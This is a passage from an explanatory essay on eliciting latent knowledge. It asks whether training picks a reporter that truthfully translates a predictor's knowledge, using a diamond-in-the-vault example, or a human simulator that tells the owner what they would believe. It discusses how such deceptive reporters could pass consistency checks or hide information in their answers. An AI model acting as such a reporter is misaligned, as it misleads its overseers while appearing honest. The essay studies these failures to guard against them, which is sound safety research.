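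Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so any one run misses some concepts that a person would recognise. If the vault's owner searched a dictionary and found no feature for "diamond", that would be only weak evidence that the predictor lacked the concept. Finding one wouldn't prove that the predictor uses that feature as a unit. The language model was the same in every run, so the differences come from the tool, and shared training data can't explain them.

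Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing features from the smaller group did little harm to the model's predictions, and many of those features responded only to word fragments or punctuation.

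The features that didn't reappear still covered roughly the same region of the vector space each time, just as two grids laid over a field at different angles can both cover the whole field without sharing any lines. The information is in the model, but the tool doesn't always divide it up the same way.

The unstable features were also rarer, active on about 0.18% of positions in the text, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. This could be a problem for the vault, because tampering is rare in a predictor's data. A feature for "there is a screen over the camera" might well appear in some runs and not in others.

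Some evidence suggests that separate models have matching features. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a method for identifying corresponding autoencoder features in language models with different designs. These matches are more useful for translation than an average similarity score because each concerns one feature. But models trained on similar photographs or text can be expected to develop the same features, and a match between two models doesn't show that a person has the concept.

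### Comparing models with people

The clearest comparison with people is about colour. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding by Abdou and colleagues that language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people arrange colours by how similar they look. But people wrote that text, so the models may have learned this arrangement from human descriptions of colour.

Huh and colleagues also arranged colours based on which ones appear near each other in photographs, and got roughly the same result. This is better evidence that the structure comes from the world, since no language is involved. But it still depends on human senses, because cameras record the colours that people see. Colour is also an easy case, because a few dimensions describe it and people can check the result by looking, which they can't do for a concept like "theft".

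Vision models also match people's judgments of which images look alike, even when the models' training has no obvious connection to those judgments. Huh and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues that found this. A person and a model can rate the same two images as similar for different reasons, so this match is at best a hint about which concepts they share.

Other researchers compare models with brain activity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who recorded a vector of brain activity for each of many words. They used about 90% of the words to fit a linear map, which computes each number in the brain vector as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector. The map accurately predicted the brain vectors for the other 10%. So a very simple translation between a model and a human brain can extend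 to new words.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions about the brain from the Platonic hypothesis. If models and brains are approaching the same representation of reality, larger models should match brains better, as should models trained on more kinds of tasks or data. The review discusses stronger convergence in models that combine several kinds of data. But these models are also trained on more of what people see, so shared experience could explain the stronger convergence just as well. Huh and colleagues themselves cite work by Conwell and colleagues showing that training data strongly affects how well a vision model matches the brain.

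A map fitted to brain recordings is also limited by what the person knows. In Goldstein's experiment, the person and the model process the same words, so the map has a brain vector as its target. But the vault's owner doesn't know that the diamond is gone, so a recording of the owner's brain would give the translator the owner's mistaken belief as its target.

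## If a translation exists, is it the only one that fits?

Quine popularised the idea that very different theories can make the same predictions, and he raised a related problem about translation. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", and the linguist can keep either translation by adjusting how they translate other words. Similarly, even if some function of the predictor's variables is the right translation of "the diamond is in the vault", other functions may agree with it on everything the vault's owner can check.

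### Two mappings that fit the same labels

In an invented example, the predictor's state consists of two numbers, u and v, each either 0 or 1. The first tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, and the second tracks whether the door is shut. The owner sees the numbers but doesn't know what they track. In the training data, either the diamond is safe behind a shut door, or a thief has taken it and left the door open. The owner labels one case of each kind by answering "Is the diamond in the vault?"

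| State | u | v | Owner's label | If "diamond" means u | If "diamond" means v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | none | yes | no |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | none | no | yes |

Both mappings fit both labels. They disagree in state 4, where a thief has taken the diamond and shut the door behind them.

There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to four states, and four of them fit the labels. The table shows two of these. Of the other two, one gives "yes" only when u and v are both 1, and the other gives "yes" when at least one of them is 1. In general, if there are n states and the owner has labelled k of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ mappings fit. A predictor with 20 such numbers has 1,048,576 states, so even 1,000 labelled states would leave 2 to the power 1,047,576 mappings that fit.

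The mapping that uses v accurately reports something the predictor has computed, but under the wrong name. It isn't a human simulator, because it doesn't model the owner's reasoning. A label for state 4 would expose the mistake, but the owner can't supply one if the theft works in a way they don't understand.

### Making every answer come out true

In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name in a set of sentences and a meaning to each description. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard kind, has at least one interpretation that makes all of them true. Truth under some interpretation is therefore easy to achieve, since one can choose the interpretation to suit the sentences.

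A reporter trained only to match the owner's answers can exploit this "cheap model-theoretic truth", because any interpretation of the predictor's states that makes those answers true will be rewarded. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation, but here all the corrections come from the owner's side.

A flexible enough reporter could even choose a new interpretation for every question. Each answer would then be true under some interpretation of the predictor's state, but the owner would learn nothing from that interpretation. It is unclear whether a reporter could learn to do this without also learning to predict the owner's answers.

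Requiring the answers to depend on the predictor's state doesn't solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that uses the state as a "random seed", an arbitrary number for making random choices. The reporter computes which situations are consistent with the footage and how likely each one is, then uses the seed to pick one. In the earlier example, where the owner should be 99.9% confident after seeing the footage, about 999 in 1,000 of this reporter's answers would be that the diamond is there. Changing the predictor's state could change the answer, but the answer would contain nothing the predictor had computed about the diamond.

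A good fit can count against a mapping. If the predictor wrongly expects a theft to fail, a faithful translation reports that mistaken belief and contradicts the owner's correct label. A mapping that exploits a coincidence in the predictor's state might match the label and score better. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. We should therefore be suspicious of a mapping under which the predictor is never wrong.

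### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they claim that a neural network implements a particular algorithm. Many of them rely on causal abstraction, a theory that requires the network and the algorithm to respond to changes in the same way. To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a "base" and a "source", and records the vector of activations at some layer for each. A function φ, the alignment map, rewrites each vector as a list of new variables. The researcher copies one of these variables, or a group of them, from the source to the base, converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish:

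h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen variables taken from φ(h_source))

The test succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of successful tests is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

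- It is possible to list all the inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test perfectly for some φ, because φ can supply the algorithm's structure even when the network doesn't have it. Roughly, each vector of activations identifies its input, so a complicated enough φ can make every swap produce activations that lead to the required output.

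The experiments show that people can find such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible φ, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training.

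This result has limits. For a small network that compared pairs of objects, one of the proposed algorithms never got above about 50% accuracy on a task with two possible answers, probably because the map was still not flexible enough. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps for the mango task failed on names outside the maps' training data. They compare the theorem to an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the available examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

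If we allow every possible map, finding one that fits is meaningless, but if we allow only linear maps, we may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, although in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. In the vault example, a useful precaution would be to run the same search on an untrained copy of the predictor. If "the diamond is in the vault" fits the copy equally well, finding it in the trained predictor is no evidence that the predictor has learned anything about diamonds.

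### Simple maps and interventions

In the two-number example, simplicity rules out mappings that combine the numbers, because reading one number is simpler. That leaves u and v as the candidates for "diamond". An intervention can then distinguish between them. Changing u from 1 to 0 should make the predicted footage show an empty pedestal, while changing v should make it show an open door.

Even a linear map can pass an intervention test for a concept that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrate this with the false grammar rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent language model follows this rule, but a model may record the subject's gender in one direction of its activations and control the verb's number in another, and a linear map can connect the two directions.

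A version with invented numbers shows how. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and suppose the rest of the network ignores it. Let n control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now use the linear map:

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

For "man", this gives (−1, 0). Copying the first variable from "woman" gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the network outputs "are". The map holds the difference between g and n fixed, so n rises with g, which makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

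Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also found such a map for the absurd grammar rule in a billion-parameter Pythia model.

It is more worrying when the proposed concept is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. A published benchmark suggested that language models might have a variable for this too. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a map under which swapping the supposed variable changed the answer by ten, as it should. But when they deleted the two dimensions of the activations that the map used, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to add without this variable, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing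 parts. It may still have a carry variable that the map didn't find.

These results suggest a stricter test, which is whether the direction that separates the inputs also steers the output. In genuine subject-verb agreement, the direction that separates singular subjects from plural ones also controls the verb. In the two spurious cases, the separating and steering directions were at right angles. We can also test whether deleting a variable damages the behaviour it supposedly explains. But this second test is weakest when the owner most needs it, because once a screen covers the camera, the diamond's location no longer affects the footage, and deleting the variable for it may do no damage.

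Even a genuine match between a network and an algorithm under interventions may not determine a single translation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even agreement under every corresponding intervention doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

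### Checking many concepts at once

A wrong mapping can fit one word more easily than a whole vocabulary. Suppose the owner also asks whether the door is shut, and answers "yes" in state 1 and "no" in state 2. A mapping that swaps the two words, so that "diamond" means v and "door" means u, still fits all four labels. But a thief has to open the door before taking the diamond, so v changes before u. Under the swapped mapping, the diamond would regularly disappear while the door was still shut. Each relation between concepts can help reveal a wrong mapping, because few things in the physical world can be swapped without changing how they relate to everything else.

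Structure alone can still be ambiguous. Without its labels, a diagram of planets orbiting the sun could pass for the old picture of electrons orbiting a nucleus. To tell which it is, we need some connection to the outside world. The pixels of the video provide that connection for the predictor, but only for things that affect those pixels.

The history of a variable may also help researchers choose between translations. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people have passed the name on. Similarly, researchers could note when a variable first appears during training. If it forms when the training data first includes footage of diamonds, "diamond" is a better guess than "door". They would have to keep checking, because later training could change what the variable tracks.

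Consistency checks can catch some bad reporters. Christiano and colleagues imagine two situations with nearly the same actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first may be simulating a human. But they suspect that for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest strategy can pass them all, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. Choosing between several consistent stories also requires preferring some kinds of explanation, such as simple ones that have worked before.

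### What natural latents settle

Natural latents provide such a preference because, by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any two of them over the same observables determine each other. In the gemstone example, preferring natural latents excludes variables that add the state of a lamp to the stone's colour, and variables that omit part of what the two photographs have in common.

The theorem doesn't determine which value goes with which word. The predictor might record the colour as 0 or 1, and either could mean "clear". A variable with four values allows 24 pairings. The right pairing is easy to find when the owner can see the answer, because one photograph of a clear stone shows which number the predictor uses for "clear".

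Dividing a natural latent into parts is harder. Suppose that two sets of sensors each reveal both u and v, and have nothing else in common. The natural latent is then the pair (u, v), but the theorem does not establish that "diamond" refers to u and "door" to v. Both mappings in the table are functions of this latent, so the theorem rules out neither.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) helps somewhat with this division. It proves that if a linear function converts one network's activations into another's at adjacent layers, then the networks' individual axes must also match, apart from order and scale. The proof assumes that the networks have similar designs, that their task is hard enough, and that they make real use of their non-linear steps. Two such networks would therefore divide up their information in the same way. But the proof doesn't cover matching a network to a person, and we would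 still have to find out which axis to call "diamond".

Naturalness also doesn't favour the diamond over people's beliefs about it, because "a person would think the diamond is there" could be a natural latent over the footage and what people later say about it.

### Recognising the right translation

Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognise the right correspondence when they saw it. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way to turn the results into video. Discovering the program's rules through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. But if we could watch the simulation run, we might work out in only a few years which parts were people and objects, and the answer might then "click into place". If people can recognise a correct correspondence this easily, developers might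 be able to use that ability to train a reporter.

Geiger and colleagues suggest a more testable sign of a good mapping, that it predicts what a system will do in new situations. If a child uses a general method to tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, the child should also manage when arrows replace the faces. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. The maps that failed on new names in the mango task would not pass this test. The owner could fit a mapping on some kinds of theft and test it on others, but only on thefts that eventually leave visible evidence, such as a screen that later rips.

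Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with their own hope, because they cannot describe how people, given enough time, would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net that makes good predictions. Without that description, they say, they still face the original problem of a person looking at an unfamiliar net, and a naive search for a reporter might find a human simulator. Feeling that an answer fits is little protection against this, because a human simulator gives exactly the answers that its owner already finds convincing.

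## Would a shared target make training select the direct translator?

Suppose the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for the vault's predictor, and one of its variables records whether the diamond is in the room. A direct translator could then be short, because it would only have to read that variable. Training could still produce a human simulator, because both reporters match every correct label, so which one results depends on the training method.

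A reader of the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (early 2022) asked whether any known training strategy works perfectly when the model has a concept of "the diamond is in the room". The reply was that the centre always assumes the model knows the answer and could translate it fairly easily, given the right incentive. The worry is that the loss functions people can think of may reward running the human's inference instead. This doesn't fully answer the question, because a translation that is easy for a very capable AI can still be far more complicated than reading one variable.

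Christiano and colleagues come closer to an answer when they discuss interpretability. If a single neuron encodes the answer to a question, they think people could find that neuron fairly easily, either by looking through the neurons or by training a reporter with a preference for simplicity. Finding the answer is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internal state.

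A preference of this kind takes the form of a penalty added to the loss:

total loss = labelling loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the labels are correct, both reporters have the same labelling loss, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties and, for each, describe a predictor for which training could still select a bad reporter.

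### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain the owner's whole model of the world, including the relations between concepts and a procedure for inference, while a direct translator needs only the functions that pick out each concept. Penalising complexity, for example by keeping the reporter's weights small, might therefore favour the translator. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator would need only the rules for a few concepts but the simulator would still need the entire model.

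The counterexample is a very large predictor, because translation can get longer as the predictor grows, while simulation doesn't. If the predictor works with low-level physics, a translator that counts the people in a room might have to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, but they add that translation may already be complex because existing networks look so complicated inside.

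Their Game of Life example shows where the extra length comes from. The humans in that world never see individual cells, so they know objects only by their behaviour. An "E", for instance, has 13 cells and moves along a row or column at speed 2, and active regions emit one on 0.1% of steps.

A human simulator needs these descriptions of behaviour, while a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object. The five-cell "D" fits into a 3-by-3 square, so nine bits are enough to specify it. If a D filled a 1,000-by-1,000 square, listing its cells could take up to a million bits, but the description "moves diagonally at speed 1" would stay the same length. The translator would also need more computation, because it has to check every cell of the pattern. If the predictor already had a variable for "there is a D here", the translator could skip both the list and the check.

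A toy comparison with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the predictor has N variables, so specifying one takes log₂ N bits. Suppose also that without a shared target, the rule for "the diamond is in the room" has to specify one variable in every 1,024, which takes (N / 1,024) × log₂ N bits. With a shared target, the translator has to specify only one variable, plus one bit for which value means "yes", which takes log₂ N + 1 bits. A simulator that contains its own model of the owner takes a million bits, however large the predictor is.

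| Variables in the predictor | Translator, no shared target | Translator, shared target | Simulator with its own human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20,480 bits | 21 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | about 31 million bits | 31 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | about 43 billion bits | 41 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

Training always selects the direct translator when there is a shared target, and making the predictor a thousand times larger then adds only ten bits to the translator's description length. Without a shared target, training selects the direct translator only in the smallest predictor.

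The concept can depend on several variables. If it is an arbitrary function of ten yes-or-no variables in the billion-variable predictor, naming them takes 300 bits and a table of answers for every combination takes another 1,024. With 20 variables, the table alone takes more than a million bits, so the simulator is again shorter. But many rules aren't arbitrary and don't need a full table. For the predictor with a node for every point in space, one short rule, repeated at every point, is enough. The translator therefore needs a short rule, and the rule is simplest when the concept is a single variable.

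Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* sets out an earlier version of the argument, in which honest answers, unlike human-style ones, require a correspondence between the two models. Christiano lists as one possible solution that this correspondence may be simple after all. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant objects that a strict demand for simplicity could exclude the direct translator. Another narrows the task to predictors that already compute something close to what the reporter needs, which is roughly what a shared target would provide.

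### Computation time

Looking up an answer should take less computation than inferring it from the footage, so a penalty on slow reporters might also favour the translator. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, translation may involve so many of them that even a small operation on each requires a lot of computation in total.

The translator does have an advantage that could grow with the predictor. It can reuse the results of difficult inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to start from the footage. This advantage disappears if the training cases require only easy inference. If they require practically impossible inference, such as recovering an encrypted message, both reporters could fail, and training would favour neither. Developers would need cases that are hard to work out from the footage but take little computation to answer from the predictor's state. Christiano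 and colleagues find this approach much more hopeful than the complexity penalty, but leave the search for such cases open.

A compact variable would remove the need for especially difficult cases, because reading it takes one step and even an easy inference takes more.

### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes the second part of the video last. A direct translator should need only the facts that lead up to the video, so a reporter that depends on the finished video looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter for both the computation that produces the variables it reads and the computation it does itself. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, the reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating everything the predictor does.

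Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen rips, because that determines what the owner will think.

But sometimes the predictor computes what the owner will believe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. For example, a robber might first make the camera show the diamond permanently, and then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. If the predictor computes the tampering at step 40 and the theft at step 60, it is already clear at step 40 that the owner will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or the owner is sure to think so can stop at step 40. This shortcut gives the right answers in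 training, so if it ever saves time there, training may select it.

A shared target does little about this counterexample, because it depends on when the predictor computes a fact, not on how many bits it takes to find that fact. The predictor might not compute the value of its diamond variable until step 60, even if that variable is perfectly compact. A complexity penalty could help, since the shortcut needs rules for recognising two situations and the translator needs only one variable.

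### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test whether node 38 equals node 187, so rearranging the predictor's nodes would make the translator's answers meaningless. A human simulator needs only the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that stores the video the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter based on the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

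The idea behind this penalty is that the parameters of a translator can also help describe the predictor, because knowing the human model and the translation reveals a good deal about the predictor. Describing the predictor and the translator together might therefore take few more bits than describing the predictor alone.

A bad reporter can get around the penalty by memorising the predictor. Before each answer it checks a random part of the predictor, gives a nonsensical answer if anything has changed, and otherwise simulates a human, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising a complicated predictor takes many bits, but a Game of Life predictor can have a vast number of cells and only a few lines of rules. Its description must also include how the grid starts, including any humans in it. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty, but they consider the question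 open.

Natural abstraction would probably make this penalty less useful. A translator that reads one variable works with every predictor that represents the diamond in that variable, even if the rest of the network differs. It also gives only about 31 bits of information about a billion-variable predictor, so it can't shorten the predictor's description by much. However, the penalty is also less necessary when the translator is that short.

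### Inconsistent answers

People can also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs, including inputs that nobody can label. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which some innocent-looking actions, such as repeatedly accessing one place in memory, corrupt the camera. After such actions, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while a person who doesn't know the mechanism assigns 1%. Both assign a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the robber. The predictor therefore assigns about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe.

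When the diamond does look safe, the person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, because each had a 1% chance and either would explain the footage. Across all these cases, the human simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, without this strong negative correlation. Training could penalise the correlation as a sign that the reporter is explaining the footage with the wrong model.

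A bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, look for events that will show a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers to hide it. To do this, it needs information about where the human model goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model of intermediate size might be enough to provide this, without running the enormous predictor many times. If the human model has size n and the predictor has size 10¹² × n, a model of size 2n could reveal many of the errors the predictor would, using a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires. They don't consider this argument conclusive, and think some consistency check may still give the translator a large advantage.

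A compact variable makes that more likely. If translation takes one step, even running the human model takes more computation than reporting the truth, and the bad reporter needs further computation for its adjustments.

### Predictors that model their owner

So far, the human simulator has needed its own model of the owner, but the predictor may already contain one. A predictor that forecasts both people and diamonds needs variables for what people will think, and a reporter can read those too.

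Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives two reasons why training may produce a model that predicts human answers. One is that the model can reuse its machinery for predicting people, but may have to build new machinery to express its own knowledge in words. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives an illustrative example in which the model of the world takes a trillion bits, honest answering adds 10,000, and predicting human answers adds 1,000. Predicting human answers takes fewer bits because it only has to point to what people put into the training set, while honest answering needs rules that connect human language with the model's own variables.

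In the toy comparison, a reporter that reads the owner's belief from the billion-variable predictor needs 31 bits, the same as the direct translator. This tie is an inference from Christiano's argument, which doesn't cover a predictor with a compact variable for each human concept. The inference assumes the predictor represents the owner's belief as compactly as it represents the diamond.

Training could even select against the direct translator if it has to answer many kinds of question, because translating 300 concepts takes 300 pointers, or 9,300 bits, while a single pointer to "what the owner would answer" covers them all. But a predictor that models language may already connect the word "diamond" with its own variable for diamonds, and a translator that reused such connections might need only one general rule. Which reporter is shorter would depend on how the particular network stores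 its concepts and their connections to words.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this kind of reuse but concentrate on simulators that build their own model of humans. They consider these simulators the harder problem, because a reporter prevented from reusing the predictor's model of people could still build another. With a shared target, reuse becomes the harder problem. In the toy comparison, a simulator with its own model loses by almost a million bits, so the direct translator's main competitor is the reporter that borrows the predictor's model.

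A predictor trained only on footage of an empty room might have no variable for the owner's beliefs. But Christiano and colleagues think reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. According to a summary in the comments on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a follow-up considered preventing the AI from learning about humans but found this hard in practice.

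*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained on human data benefits more from knowing what people judge to be true than from knowing what is true. To predict what someone will do when they see a tree, the model needs to know how that person recognises trees, including which fakes would fool them. Whether the object is "actually" a tree matters less. The post expresses some hope that "actually a tree" is also a useful concept for predicting everything else, but predicts that the concepts of more capable models will move further from ours.

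The same post reports Collin Burns's argument that very few bits are needed to distinguish "true" from "what people think is true" inside a given model. A list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge at the time, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would be enough. In the vault example, one correctly labelled case of successful tampering would distinguish the variable for the diamond from the variable for the owner's belief, but the owner can't supply that label.

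Connections to other variables might separate the two without such a label. Christiano and colleagues suggest using them to rule out a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron. On an ordinary day, changing the variable for the owner's belief should affect what the owner does, but not what is on the pedestal. This would be a good reason to want compact variables even if they don't make the honest reporter shorter than its competitor.

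Christiano also proposed a way to cancel the advantage of 9,000 bits in the earlier numbers. A model gets two heads, one for honest answers and one for predicting human answers:

1. Training first specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000.
2. It then fills in the other half on condition that the two heads agree on the training set. If only one in 2 to the power 10,000 possible models of people would use language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits.

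The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for predicting human answers alone. So the proposal could at best remove the disadvantage of honest answers. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them.

### Labelling errors

The human simulator's ability to reproduce labelling mistakes helps it only when the mistakes are predictable. Neither reporter can anticipate random slips.

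The toy comparison gives a rough idea of how many mistaken labels it takes for the translator to lose. Naming one case out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the translator needs about 20 bits to memorise each mistaken label as an exception. It would take about 50,000 predictable mistakes to use up its lead of almost a million bits over a simulator that has its own human model. If the translator is tied with a reporter that reads the owner's belief from the predictor, a single mistake makes it lose. Christiano points out that if people keep adding labels and making such mistakes, predicting human answers eventually wins, however strongly the training method favours honesty.

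Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage:

- People could compare each answer with an alternative, and penalise it only if it is unambiguously worse. An honest answer should then rarely incur a loss, even if a person would have worded it differently.
- An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled.
- Developers could search for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and then recheck those labels or discard them.

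A shared target would also help by reducing the number of labels training needs to find the direct translator, since a translator that reads one variable should need fewer labels than one with millions of bits of rules. With fewer labels, it is easier to avoid every mistake. If training needs only 10,000, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no mistakes, whereas if it needs a billion, people would have to be almost impossibly careful. However, developers would have to check that whatever speeds up learning the direct translator doesn't speed up learning the human simulator even more.

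Yudkowsky puts more weight on labelling errors and expects them to cause problems when AI is sufficiently powerful. Christiano and colleagues focus on the case without errors because they think a method that strongly favours honesty on perfect data would also tolerate some mistakes. That argument depends on how strongly the method favours honesty, so it is weak if the method barely favours one reporter over the other.

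### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for training an honest reporter in January and February 2022. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and paid out $274,000 in total, including honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published by then, but it did not have to solve the problem. The centre found new counterexamples to the winning proposals, and most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

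The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $20,000 prize for Sam Marks, who proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the reporter's answers. For example, thieves might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on until the tenth attempt, when the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe.

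Defining a small change is difficult. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning. A compact variable for the diamond has the same problem, since changing it barely alters the predictor's state but reverses the correct answer.

Several proposals rewarded reporters whose answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A shared target wouldn't prevent this, but hiding information would make the reporter more complicated than one that just reads a variable.

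A proposal from Abram Demski uses the reporter to intervene on the predictor. To test what would follow if the answer to a question were different, training makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer, reruns the later computation, and has a person judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. This is much easier if each answer depends on a few fixed variables, but the Alignment Research Center doesn't think every predictor allows that. For example, if a predictor lists facts in the order it detects them, facts about the diamond have no fixed place in the list.

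Without a shared target at a fixed location, a bad reporter can watch one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats them as a coded description of the imaginary situation and answers as a person would. Having such a target makes the honest version of the test possible, and a complexity penalty could then count against the bad reporter's extra machinery.

Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. They hoped that the reporter for the simplest predictor would be honest, and that each small update to the reporter would be easier than switching to simulating a human. But a predictor may gradually introduce an entirely different way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it could start by making forecasts from moving objects and later average in forecasts from individual cells. Even if the new forecasts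 have little weight at first, the direct translator needs a complete set of rules for them, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. If both ways of predicting have a compact variable for each object, the updated reporter needs only a few more pointers. Natural abstraction would therefore help this proposal more than most, if the concepts stay compact as the predictor changes.

Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, and would distrust a plan if any of the reporters reported tampering. One direct translator among them could then be enough, as long as developers don't discard it for disagreeing with the others. Some contest entries proposed selecting reporters that agree with each other. The Alignment Research Center rejected this approach because, if training tends to produce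 human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them too.

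## Can training feedback guarantee honest reports?

Each of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples defeats one way of favouring the direct translator, but some other use of feedback might still work. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result about training methods that can't distinguish between systems that do equally well in training. They assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so their proof also tests how much a shared ontology helps.

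### Causal influence diagrams

The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of node. Chance nodes describe the world, decision nodes are the AI's choices, and utility nodes are the rewards for those choices. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the AI knows that node's value when it chooses. A separate policy specifies how the AI decides, by giving the probability of each answer for each possible set of information.

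Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so it has arrows to them, and they have arrows to the AI's answer. But nobody recorded the sunshine itself, so it has no arrow to the answer. It also has no arrow to the reward, because the developers can't reward an answer based on something they don't know.

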